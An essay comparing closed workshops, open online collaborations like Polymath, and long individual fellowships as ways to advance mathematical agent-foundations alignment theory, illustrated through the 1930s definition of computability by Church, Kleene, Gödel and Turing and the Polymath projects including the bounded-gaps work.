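# Workshops, open online collaboration and long fellowships as ways of making progress in mathematical alignment theory

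## The problems, the three formats and how progress is judged

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them want. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing models. Agent foundations is a smaller, mathematical and philosophical branch, whose researchers ask what agents are and how idealised agents reason, make decisions and trust their successors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley ran most of the early work. Its technical agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, included sections on realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and "Vingean reflection", the question of how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself.

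It is hard to organise people around problems like these. In most of mathematics a team knows what it is trying to prove, but researchers in agent foundations often have a strong sense that a word means something without having a definition of it. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, still treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as unfinished work. Researchers can meet in a small group for a week or so, work publicly online with anyone who joins, or find funding for one person to think for a year or more. The best arrangement depends on the part of the work and on what counts as progress.

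### Pre-paradigmatic problems

People in the field often call it pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which used "paradigm" for a past achievement that a scientific community accepts as the foundation for further work. The achievement has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Before a field has a paradigm, it has competing schools. In the first half of the eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some of those who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to win everyone else over to his theory. The theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively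 charged bodies, but it ended the constant arguing over fundamentals and let electricians get on with more detailed work.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an accepted achievement of this sort suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them, and supplies the standard for judging proposed solutions. Agent foundations suffers most from the lack of that standard. In *Open Problems Create Paradigms*, Wentworth proposes testing whether a problem is well-posed by showing a proposed solution to 50 researchers and seeing whether they agree that it solves the problem. Wentworth thought that problems about embedded agency (agents that are part of the world they reason about) would probably fail this test. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* records a conversation in which Wentworth put alignment "maybe 3" paradigms away from the right one.

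Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by a research group in the field, says that researchers do agree on a rough cluster of phenomena and problems. They lack shared concepts, theories and methods, so Dovetail words many of its research problems as searches for definitions. Kuhn's scheme also fits mathematics rather badly. He exempted mathematics from the usual pattern because, he said, its first paradigms date from prehistory. People in agent foundations agree on what a proof is but disagree about which objects to prove things about.

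### Logical uncertainty, and a conjecture for contrast

What probability should a reasoner with limited computing time give to a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or refuted?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about mathematical statements that one could settle by computation but has not yet. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with a computer that runs a known program. If the program's input depends on an unseen coin toss, an observer's doubt about the output is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, the observer can know everything about the set-up and still be unsure of the output, but can remove the doubt by calculating, without any new observation.

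Standard probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about logical facts. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, then φ implies "1 + 1 = 3", so its probability must be zero. Either way, the ideal reasoner already knows whether the digit is a 7. This problem was familiar by 1950, and several later authors proposed suspending the law until someone has proved the implication, but that does not settle what probability to assign before then.

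Researchers collected properties that a good method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims should have. The claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7 should get about 10%. The claims that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1 should have probabilities that add up to no more than 1, even before anyone can run the program. The method should be computable, which rules out a 2013 proposal by Hutter and colleagues. Each requirement sounds sensible, but together they did not define a precise problem, and nobody could say when the list was complete. Garrabrant and colleagues name this as a major obstacle: "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on the subject, admitted that no satisfactory theory yet existed. Mathematicians generally don't quantify this kind of uncertainty, as *Plausibility and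 probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) points out, so their practice offers little to copy. Garrabrant and colleagues' own partial answer is logical induction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), published after it, described it as an early attempt and still asked what characterises good reasoning of this kind.

The Riemann hypothesis was a much harder problem, though of a much easier kind. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, released a proof. It consisted of 17 million lines of code for Lean, software that checks every step of a formally written proof, and came with no ordinary paper (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician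 just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) describes mathematicians struggling to follow any of it.

Checkers needed about a day to agree that an unreadable Lean proof had settled the Riemann Hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists the four questions they had to answer: whether the code compiled, whether it proved the intended theorem, whether it exploited a bug in Lean's core, and whether the formal statement of the hypothesis meant the same as the informal one. A theory of logical uncertainty would get stuck on the last question, because there is no agreed informal statement to compare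 with. Lean could confirm that an algorithm meets a proposed criterion for good reasoning, but not that the criterion is the right one.

### Mathematics, science or neither

Whether a definition is right depends partly on facts about the world, and researchers disagree about how much they need to check those facts. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, argued that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its subject is a real phenomenon, as in science, but Altair spends the working day reading mathematics books, thinking hard and trying to formulate and prove theorems, and could not think of an experiment that would help. The model is the theory of computation, most of which people worked out without experiments once they had the right definition.

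The longest reply came from a self-described outsider to AI safety, who argued that people find out through experiments whether a piece of mathematics describes anything. This critic also saw a selection effect, since people hear about the elegant mathematics that later proved useful but not about the far larger amount that never did. Computation may have been a lucky case of an intuitive idea that happened to have a clean formal version. Another commenter answered that Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines all came from first-principles thinking, that most experiments also come to nothing, and that base rates don't account for how much the successes were worth. A further critic compared the field to string theory, saying that both deal in extremes nobody can test, the Planck scale and idealised superintelligence. Altair rejected the comparison, writing that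 the aim is a theory of agency in general that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but that after "three and change years" there was not yet a theory to test.

The selection argument seems to be a strong reason not to assume that work on agency will succeed simply because Turing's work did. It is a weaker reason to drop the work, since a theory has to exist before anyone can test it. But the critics have a point about feedback, because a researcher who expects to need several more years before making any strong claim will get few chances to learn that the approach is wrong.

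In a dialogue signed Alex and Elizabeth, Altair expects a paradigm to arrive when someone publishes a framework and other researchers recognise that it is right, as happened with Turing machines and Shannon's definition of information. Altair adds that people can feel they are no longer confused while their beliefs still make no sense. Agreement among specialists is therefore evidence of progress towards a theory, but much weaker evidence that the theory is true of real agents.

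### The three formats

| Format | Size | Duration | Who takes part | Who chooses the problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small closed workshop | Roughly 5 to 50 people in one place | Days or weeks | Invited people | Usually the organisers, at least in outline |
| Open online collaboration | No fixed limit | Often no fixed end | Anyone | Whoever starts the project |
| Long individual fellowship | One researcher | A year or more | The person the funder picks | The fellow |

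The Polymath projects, in which mathematicians worked on problems together on blogs, are a well-known example of open online collaboration. A long individual fellowship pays a researcher to work on a problem of their own choosing, with few other duties. Organisations also use "fellowship" for mentored programmes of about ten weeks to a few months, in which a newcomer does a project under a senior researcher.

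Projects mix the formats. Fellows go to workshops, people who met at a workshop continue working together by email or on a forum, and the founders of an open project may have chosen its question privately. Crediting a format with a result usually means working out where one particular step happened.

### Stages of the work and signs of progress

Theory work can usefully be divided into five stages: finding the question, fixing the definition, proving results, checking them, and spreading them to others. The order is loose, since people often return to the definition after a proof fails. The stages can also take very different amounts of time. For the Riemann hypothesis, the question and the definitions were in place by 1859, the proof took until 2026, the check took a day, and the spreading has hardly begun. According to Torres's summary of his reaction, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson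 expects distilling the ideas to take years. In agent foundations, finding the question and fixing the definition can take up most of the time. The choice of format probably also matters most at those two stages now, because AI can prove some extremely hard results once somebody has stated them exactly.

Four things count as signs of progress here: a definition that others adopt, a theorem or counterexample, a vague question made well-posed, and later work that builds on the result. One line of work in Levine's survey, on the Prisoner's Dilemma, has produced most of them. In this game, each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Barász, Christiano and colleagues considered a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. They proved that two copies of this program do cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting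 for the other. The program searches through proofs of unlimited length, which no real machine can do, so Critch developed a version that only searches proofs up to a length limit k. Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean. The vague question of whether this could work in practice has become an exact problem on Levine's list: to find, for a specific proof system, an explicit limit above which two copies cooperate.

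Some signs of progress are more convincing than others. A definition used only by its inventors' friends is weak evidence, and a theorem can be correct but irrelevant to the problem. Later work by people with no stake in the original result is stronger evidence.

Paper counts are a simple but misleading measure of progress. Kuhn observed that short articles for fellow specialists become the normal way to publish only once a field has a paradigm, so a paper count is a measure designed for mature fields. Altair would have received little credit by that measure for those three years, whether or not they were wasted. Counting papers can also reward partial results over complete ones. MIRI reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that it could make probabilities respect logical relations between statements, and could separately get the 10% for a distant digit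 of π, but could not easily do both at once. At least two papers covered the separate results, and one later paper, on logical induction, covered the combination. AI has made paper counts even less reliable. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of them from a single prompt.

The alternative is to judge progress by reading the work. Open Philanthropy, a funder, gathered reviews from its own staff and from outsiders for *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). This method is slow and depends on the reviewers' taste, but it addresses whether the result matters.

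### Selection

The selection effect that Altair's critic described also applies to research formats. People mostly write about the workshops, online projects and fellowships that worked. A week-long workshop where twelve people failed to understand each other leaves little record, and so does a fellowship spent on a definition that turned out to be useless. Famous cases can therefore show that a format sometimes produces a good definition or a proof, but not how often.

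Comparing the results of the three formats also partly compares the people who take part, because the formats draw different participants. Funders give long fellowships to researchers who already look exceptional and who might have done well under any arrangement. Workshop organisers invite people they expect to be useful. Someone who volunteers for an open project may have more free time than a professor, or may like working in public.

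The formats also tend to be used on different problems. A task that splits into many small, checkable pieces suits a crowd, and an organiser who knows this will pick such a task. Someone who wants to spend three years working out what "agent" means is unlikely to put the question to a crowd. If the crowd finishes in two months and the fellow does not finish, the difference may be due entirely to the problems. Dated records of who had which idea, and where, help with this because they at least link a format to a particular stage of the work.

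## Defining computability in the 1930s: a research fellow in Cambridge and a small group in Princeton

Most of the steps by which logicians defined computability in the 1930s can be dated from letters, lecture notes and interviews, so this case allows a fairly close comparison of two ways of working. The logicians needed to define "effectively calculable". They call a method effective, as long multiplication is, if it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, reaches its result in a finite number of steps, and can be carried out with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), descriptions like this lack rigour because they don't explain what insight and ingenuity are. A small group at Princeton and a research fellow at Cambridge both found exact replacements, and both published in 1936.

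### The decision problem

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, the main problem of mathematical logic. The task was to find an effective method for determining whether any given formula of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") is provable. Hilbert's student Heinrich Behmann compared such a method to a philosophers' stone, because mathematicians could then leave proving theorems to labourers. Logicians already had methods for several fragments of the logic, and could recognise them as effective without a definition of the term.

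G. H. Hardy told an audience in 1928 that he did not expect any such system of rules to exist. John von Neumann suspected the same, but wrote in 1927 that "no clue whatsoever exists" as to how to prove it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rise and Fall of the Entscheidungsproblem* recounts. A proof that no effective method will work has to cover every possible effective method, including those nobody has thought of yet, so it requires an exact definition of an effective method.

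The decision problem therefore required a definition of computability that was exact enough to support an impossibility proof and broad enough to cover everything a person could calculate by rote. One early candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had already turned out to be too narrow. These functions, which date from 1923, build up each value from earlier values by a fixed scheme. In 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone could calculate by rote but that was not primitive recursive.

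### Princeton: a definition saved from a failed project

From 1929 to 1931, according to Zach in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Alonzo Church was developing a new system of logic that he hoped would give all of mathematics a foundation free of paradoxes. He had not set out to define calculability. In the autumn of 1931 he taught a course on the system at Princeton. Two graduate students who took the course, Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser, went on to write their theses with him. Church asked Kleene to develop the theory of the positive integers inside the system.

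For that, Kleene needed to treat numbers as formulas. In Church's notation, λx[M] is the function that takes x to M. The numbers, as Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, wrote them, are

1 = λab.a(b), 2 = λab.a(a(b)), 3 = λab.a(a(a(b))),

and so on. The number n is an instruction to apply a to b n times. A function on the positive integers is **λ-definable** if there is a formula F which, when one applies it to the formula for any number m, turns by repeated substitution into the formula for the function's value at m. For the function "add one", F can be λnab.a(n(a,b)). If n is 2, the inner part n(a,b) becomes a(a(b)), and the whole formula becomes λab.a(a(a(b))), which is 3.

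Subtracting one is much harder, since the formula has to remove an application of a. Church had nearly convinced himself that no formula could do it. Kleene found one about two weeks into his research, he recalled in a 1984 interview (Kleene and Rosser 1985, in *The Princeton Mathematics Community in the 1930s*). By June 1932 he had developed ordinary arithmetic in the system, and he kept finding λ-definitions for other functions. These successes led Church to suspect, in late 1933 or early 1934, that every effectively calculable function is λ-definable.

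Meanwhile, in November 1934, Kleene and Rosser submitted a proof that Church's full system was inconsistent. The lecture slides *Computability Course Lecture 1* quote the logician Martin Davis's comment that this was "not exactly what one dreams of having one's graduate students accomplish for one." They also quote Kleene's recollection that Church began to speak of λ-definability as important in its own right when the full system started to look inconsistent. The part without the logical axioms was consistent and is now known as the λ-calculus.

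Kurt Gödel visited Princeton in the 1933–34 academic year and lectured there from February to May 1934. In a letter to Kleene the following year, Church reported that Gödel had found it "thoroughly unsatisfactory" to define calculability as λ-definability. Gödel suggested writing down axioms for the generally accepted properties of effective calculability and seeing what followed from them.

Towards the end of his lectures Gödel introduced another notion, which he had developed from a suggestion in a 1931 letter from Jacques Herbrand. A function is **general recursive** if a finite set of equations fixes exactly one value for each argument, and if one can always reach that value by putting numbers in for variables and replacing equals with equals. Two equations are enough for doubling:

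d(1) = 2 and d(x + 1) = d(x) + 2.

Putting x = 1 gives d(2) = d(1) + 2 = 4, and putting x = 2 gives d(3) = d(2) + 2 = 6. Other sets of equations define functions like Ackermann's, which are not primitive recursive. Gödel did not offer this kind of recursion as a definition of effective calculability either. He later said he had been "not at all convinced" at the time that it covered all possible recursions.

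Kleene then proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable ones. To translate λ-formulas into equations, he gave every formula a code number, a technique from Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness. Each substitution then becomes arithmetic that equations can describe. For the other direction, he had to build λ-formulas that carry out the calculations in the equations, and his earlier work had supplied many of the parts.

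On April 19, 1935, Church proposed to the American Mathematical Society that "effectively calculable" should mean recursive or, equivalently, λ-definable. In *Step by Recursive Step*, Sieg (1997) asks why Church waited a year to go public and why he then stated the idea in terms of Gödel's recursiveness rather than his own λ-definability. Church was probably responding to Gödel's doubts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*. The logician Emil Post considered the proposal a working hypothesis and objected to calling it a definition, because doing so "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

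### Cambridge: what a person with a pencil can do

King's College, Cambridge elected Alan Turing to a fellowship in 1935 for a dissertation in probability theory (*Alan Turing*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The fellowship paid £300 a year. The dissertation proved the central limit theorem; Turing did not know when he worked out the proof that Lindeberg had proved a similar result in 1922. The college chose Turing, then 22, for his talent rather than for a plan to do research in logic.

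Turing got the problem from a course of lectures on the foundations of mathematics that the topologist Max Newman gave in early 1935. The lectures covered Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the decision problem, which Newman had heard Hilbert speak about at the 1928 congress in Bologna. Newman later remembered telling the class that a constructive process is one that a machine could carry out, and thought this had set Turing wondering what sort of machine it would be. Turing was working on the question by the summer and submitted his paper around May 1936. As far as anyone knows, he did the work alone. He got to know von Neumann, who spent a term in Cambridge in the spring of 1935, but there is no record of whether they discussed the problem.

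Turing began with human computers, people whose job was to calculate by rote, and asked which features of their work mattered. Such a person writes symbols on squared paper and can tell only a finite number of them apart. She can take in only a limited number of squares at once and move her attention only a limited distance at a time. Her next action depends entirely on the symbols she is looking at and her "state of mind", and only a finite number of states of mind matter. Any more complicated operation can be broken down into steps that each change at most one symbol.

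A machine can do all of this. A long tape of squares replaces the paper, and a finite number of internal states replace the states of mind. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table gives the symbol to print, the direction to move and the next state. The machine scans squares one after another, even where the person looks at several at once. For example, suppose a machine has two states. In state A it prints 0, moves right and switches to B. In state B it prints 1, moves right and switches to A. The machine prints 010101…, the binary digits of one third.

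Turing had an answer to the objection that a state of mind is richer than a setting of levers and wheels. He argued that the person could do without states of mind by writing herself a note at each step, with instructions for carrying out that step and writing the next note. He also showed how to build a single universal machine that reads the table of any other machine from its own tape and imitates that machine.

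### Why no method can exist

The impossibility proof is a diagonal argument, in which a list of machines turns out to leave out something that it has to contain. Every machine's table is a finite string of symbols, so one can put all the machines in a numbered list M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Count the marks on the tape when a machine stops as its output. Now suppose that some machine could determine, for every n, whether Mₙ ever stops when it starts with the number n on its tape. A machine could then also compute this function:

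- E(n) = 1 if Mₙ never stops on n;
- E(n) = m + 1 if Mₙ stops on n with output m.

The machine that computes E must be somewhere on the list, say at number k. E has a value for every number, so Mₖ stops on k with some output m, which means E(k) = m. But by definition, E(k) = m + 1. This is a contradiction, so no machine can determine in every case whether another machine will stop.

To apply this to logic, one writes, for each machine and starting number, a formula that is provable exactly when the machine stops. A machine that solved the decision problem could then determine which machines stop, which is impossible. This theorem covers only one type of imaginary machine, so concluding that no effective method solves the decision problem also requires Turing's thesis that a machine can carry out any effective method.

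Turing's version used machines that print digits forever. The function E comes from Church's proof, which used λ-formulas instead of machines and concerned whether the substitutions ever end. Church published his result a few months before Turing. Turing learned of it while preparing his own paper and added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly what is λ-definable.

### Why Gödel changed his mind

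Gödel had doubted that λ-definability captured computability, and that his own definition was broad enough. Both turned out to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's definition, which Gödel later called "correct … beyond any doubt". Turing must therefore have persuaded him by the reasons he gave for his definition.

Kleene explained in the 1984 interview that people came to believe in λ-definability and the other Princeton definition only after finding, to their surprise, how much they could do with them, while Turing's definition was plausible in itself. A sceptic could still say that the next function might be an exception to the Princeton definitions, as Ackermann's had been to primitive recursion. Turing's argument ruled out exceptions, provided one accepted its assumptions about how a person calculates with pencil and paper. Church acknowledged this advantage in his review of Turing's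 paper, where he also coined the term "Turing machine".

Turing had come close to doing what Gödel suggested in 1934. He had stated some accepted properties of calculation and derived the rest, and in 2008 Sieg restated those properties as four axioms. The axioms are still open to question because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, any proof of Church's or Turing's thesis from them relies on the unproved thesis that they describe effective calculability correctly. Gödel questioned one of Turing's assumptions in 1972, arguing that the number of states of mind need not stay finite because the mind is "constantly developing". Turing had replaced a judgement that experts found difficult, whether λ-definability covers every calculation, with several easier ones about what a clerk can see and remember. People working on other informal notions could aim to do the same.

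### Independent convergence as evidence

In a footnote to his 1936 paper, Church described λ-definability and recursiveness as "widely different" and equally natural, and argued that their equivalence strengthened the case for both. By 1952 Kleene could add several more equivalent definitions. Every later attempt to define computability exactly has also picked out the same functions.

Georg Kreisel objected in 1965 that equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong, and asked, "what excludes the case of a systematic error?" Elliott Mendelson said more gently that the definitions might all describe something close to effective computability but not identical with it.

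They were right that agreement can't settle the matter. It can still be strong evidence, but how strong depends on how independently people reached the definitions, because colleagues who share a teacher and a notation can easily make the same mistake. The two Princeton definitions were only partly independent. The idea of general recursiveness came from Herbrand and Gödel, but Kleene had helped to develop λ-definability and also revised Gödel's definition into the form that Church used. Turing's agreement with Princeton is much stronger evidence, because he took a different approach and reached his definition before he knew of Church's. Kleene, who had good reason to stress Princeton's part, credited Turing with "his own train of thought".

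In October 1936 Post submitted an account of a worker who moves along a row of boxes, marking and erasing them by fixed rules. His model is almost the same as Turing's machine. Post knew about the Princeton work but arrived at the model independently of Turing. In the early 1920s he had devised a system that he later compared to Turing's universal machine, but he did not write a full account of it until about 1941, and that account came out only in 1965.

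This convergence makes it very unlikely that the definition is an accident of somebody's notation. The case for the definition is so strong because Turing's analysis of the clerk also gives a separate reason to think that it captures the informal notion.

### What the group and the fellowship contributed

The Princeton group worked together only loosely. Rosser described his contact with Church as "quite sporadic". Church kept the manuscript of Rosser's thesis for two or three weeks and returned it with one sentence of approval. Kleene also worked mostly on his own, and nobody outside Princeton worked on Church's system. The group was most useful at the beginning, when Church gave Kleene a problem that Kleene doubted he could have thought up himself. The students also read each other's work early. Kleene used a result of Rosser's well before it was published, and said he "couldn't have gotten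 anywhere without that".

Gödel's visit had the clearest effect on the definition. In a few months he gave the group a second definition to compare with the first, and his criticism probably changed what Church proposed in public. The visit is good evidence that a visiting critic can help a group settle on a definition, but it is also a reason not to expect too much from such meetings. Church, Kleene, Rosser and Gödel were all in the same place in the spring of 1934, and none of them found the missing argument, although Gödel had described the kind of argument that was needed.

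Turing's fellowship gave him time, and nobody required him to develop a supervisor's system. His distance from Princeton may also have helped. Kleene had spent his training on Church's logic and didn't learn standard first-order logic until later, whereas Turing started from Newman's remark about machines. But Turing got his question from a lecture course, so the best-known solitary success in the field depended on some contact with other people at the start.

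The role of money is harder to judge. Kleene made his basic discoveries about λ-definability in 1931–32, when Princeton gave him no support and he earned room and board by answering the telephone and staying overnight at a nearby school. He received a fellowship the following year because of those discoveries.

Both efforts succeeded and both had exceptional people, so selection effects mean we can't judge which arrangement works better. The timings are not comparable either. Turing took a little over a year and the Princeton group about four, but the group spent much of that time on a foundation for mathematics that turned out to be inconsistent. The case provides evidence mainly about the stage of theory work where researchers fix the definition. It provides little evidence about finding the question, because Hilbert had already posed it.

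## The Polymath projects: solving problems openly on blogs

The logicians who defined computability worked alone or in very small groups and rarely showed outsiders unfinished ideas. On January 27, 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether people could instead do research by working on one hard problem in public, with anyone free to join. He tried it a few days later, and the experiment grew into sixteen numbered Polymath projects. Participants left nearly all of their discussions online, including those that made no progress.

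### Gowers's proposal

Large groups had done mathematics before, for instance by dividing up the classification of finite simple groups or by searching for big primes on thousands of idle PCs. Gowers instead had in mind a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Michael Nielsen quotes him in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Nielsen, a physicist and writer, had prompted the proposal with an essay on doing science online. According to *Strength in numbers* (Ball, 2014), Gowers thought a crowd might have two advantages. Solving a problem sometimes takes luck, which is more likely with more contributors, and contributors bring different approaches and styles.

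Gowers drafted twelve ground rules and expanded them to fifteen after readers commented. Comments were to be short, and people could post ideas that were undeveloped or probably wrong. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the first project, quotes a rule against posting anything that needed private calculation on paper, because "we should all display our thought processes". Any paper would appear under a shared pseudonym. Tao and others later generalized the rules in the polymath blog's *General polymath rules*, which describes the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress". Such a comment should contain a real insight, which can be a reason why some approach fails, but be small enough for others to absorb and build on.

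### A theorem about tic-tac-toe

For the first project, Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which concerns strings of n digits where each digit is 1, 2 or 3. The nine strings of length 2 fit on a tic-tac-toe board, with 11, 12, 13 in the top row and 31, 32, 33 in the bottom row. A *combinatorial line* is the set of three strings made from a template with at least one wildcard x by replacing every x with 1, then with 2, then with 3. The template 1x gives the top row, x1 gives the left column, and xx gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal, 13, 22, 31, is not a combinatorial line because its first digit goes up while its second goes down.

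A player can fill at most six of the nine squares, or two thirds of the board, without completing a line. To fill six, the player leaves the second diagonal (13, 22, 31) empty, so that every row, every column and the main diagonal has a gap. Filling a seventh square always completes a line, because the two remaining empty squares cannot leave a gap in all three rows.

In higher dimensions this becomes much harder. The theorem for three digits is that for every density δ > 0 there is an n such that every set containing at least a fraction δ of the strings of length n contains a combinatorial line. Polymath Wiki's *DHJ(3)* states it in several equivalent forms. For example, on a board with enough dimensions, someone who fills 1% of the squares will complete a line, whichever squares they choose. The full theorem covers alphabets of any size.

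Furstenberg and Katznelson had already proved all of this with ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems. Gowers wanted a purely combinatorial proof of the three-digit case by an approach he had sketched, or an explanation of why that approach could not work. The participants therefore started with an exact statement they knew to be true.

### Six weeks in 2009

The discussion opened on February 1. The first replies came from Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, Jason Dyer, a high school teacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao of UCLA, who soon helped run the project. After every hundred or so comments, Gowers or Tao summarised the thread and turned loose ideas into mathematical statements. On March 10 Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved. The group had gone further than he had planned, proving the full theorem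 by a different approach from the one he had proposed. Writing up the proof took about six months. *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009) appeared under the name D.H.J. Polymath, after the theorem's initials.

The number of participants depends on what one counts as participation. Gowers and Nielsen reported 27 contributors, and MAA (2009), a report from the Mathematical Association of America, gives about 800 substantive comments. Aron (2011), in *How to build the global mathematics brain*, gives 39 contributors and 1,228 comments. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, looked only at the project's timeline of advances and found 23 people who had made notable mathematical contributions. But according to Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL*, six professional mathematicians did most of the work. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but found that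 "the number settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

A collaboration of six people who mostly know one another is large for mathematics but otherwise fairly normal. A blog post from that month, *Polymath* (2009), likened the project to an evolved form of a small research meeting devoted to one problem. Openness still made some difference, because it let in Dyer, whom the organiser of a closed workshop would probably not have invited. He could not follow the most advanced arguments, so he worked on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about how many coins one must remove from a triangular grid to destroy all the triangles in it. The puzzle did not relate to the theorem in the way people had suspected, but Aron reports that Dyer's exploration of it contributed significantly to the proof.

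### The later projects

When a Polymath project fails, it does so in public, unlike most workshops and fellowships, so the record of the series includes failures as well as successes. The table covers the first nine projects. It combines the list on the Polymath Wiki, a 2014 tally by Gil Kalai (a mathematician at the Hebrew University who ran some of the projects), and a retrospective by participants, *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014).

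| Project | Launch | Aim | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | February 2009 | A combinatorial proof of density Hales–Jewett | Full proof, published |
| 2 | February 2009 | A question on which spaces an "explicitly defined" Banach space must contain | Did not get far |
| 3 | September 2010 | The polynomial Hirsch conjecture | Interesting approaches, no definite result |
| 4 | August 2009 | A fast deterministic way to find primes | Modest partial result, published; main aim missed |
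| 5 | January 2010 | The Erdős discrepancy problem | Inactive by the end of 2012; Tao used its results in his 2015 solution |
| 6 | Proposed February 2011 | Better bounds for Roth's theorem | Did not get far |
| 7 | June 2012 | The hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Stalled; a separate paper used some of its ideas |
| 8 | June 2013 | Smaller gaps between primes | Bound cut from 70 million to 246, published |
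| 9 | November 2013 | Three conjectures related to P versus NP | One came out the wrong way |

Projects 1 and 8 clearly achieved what their founders wanted. Several others produced something useful, which anyone could build on because the discussion was public. Polymath9 was close to failing when Pavel Pudlák of the Czech Academy of Sciences sent Gowers a proof that a statement Gowers had hoped was false was true. The proof ruled out Gowers's approach, but he said he would rather know the truth than pursue something illusory.

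The shortest of the seven projects that followed was Polymath14, on homogeneous norms on groups, which began on December 16, 2017 and had a solution five days later. The wiki lists no outcome for several of the others, including Polymath10 on sunflowers and Polymath15 on the de Bruijn–Newman constant, but this does not necessarily mean they failed. Roughly two of the first nine projects succeeded on a strict reading. That rate cannot be compared with the rate for individuals or small teams, because nobody knows how often they give up on problems of similar difficulty.

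Open groups did better at checking a claimed proof and at solving competition problems. In August 2010, mathematicians and computer scientists used the same wiki to examine Vinay Deolalikar's claimed proof that P ≠ NP, and reached a strong consensus that its errors were probably beyond repair. Tao ran four "mini-polymaths", each on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and participants solved every problem within 48 hours. They knew in advance that each problem had a solution that needed no advanced theory.

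### Polymath8: from 70 million to 246

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Until 2013 nobody could prove even that infinitely many pairs differ by less than some fixed number. In May of that year Yitang Zhang, a mathematician at the University of New Hampshire who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved it with a bound of 70 million. He had worked alone, and the news surprised specialists, including Tao, who was sceptical when he first heard the rumour.

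Zhang's bound relies on **admissible sets**. A set of integers is admissible if, for every prime p, its members miss at least one of the possible remainders on division by p. For example, {0, 2, 6} is admissible, but {0, 2, 4} is not, because its members leave all three remainders on division by 3, and so one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. The hard part was proving that any admissible set with k = 3,500,000 members can be shifted along the number line to infinitely many positions where at least two of its members are prime. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the set, and Zhang had a set of that size less than 70 million wide, so infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart.

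Anyone could therefore improve the record by finding a narrower set of the same size or by making the theorem work for a smaller k. Within a week of the preprint, Mark Lewko noted on a mathematics forum that replacing one crude estimate lowered the bound to 63,374,611. Scott Morrison got it to 59,470,640 in a blog post, and other mathematicians began posting improvements in the comments. Tao planned to return to his own work, but found it hard to resist a problem where ten minutes' effort might win him a world record. On June 4, he and others turned the comment thread into Polymath8, which aimed to understand Zhang's argument and make the bound as small as possible.

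The work soon split among five groups. Two of them improved different estimates of how evenly primes are spread among remainder classes. A third combined the estimates into a single statement about primes, a fourth used that statement in a sieve (a way of isolating primes by weighting numbers) to get a smaller k, and the fifth searched by computer for the narrowest admissible set with k members. Tao compared the arrangement to a factory production line, because each group's advances went straight to the next. The record fell daily for several weeks. By the end of June k was below 1,000, and the groups eventually reached k = 632 and a gap of 4,680. The written argument ran to 163 pages, and no participant had needed to hold all of it in mind during the research.

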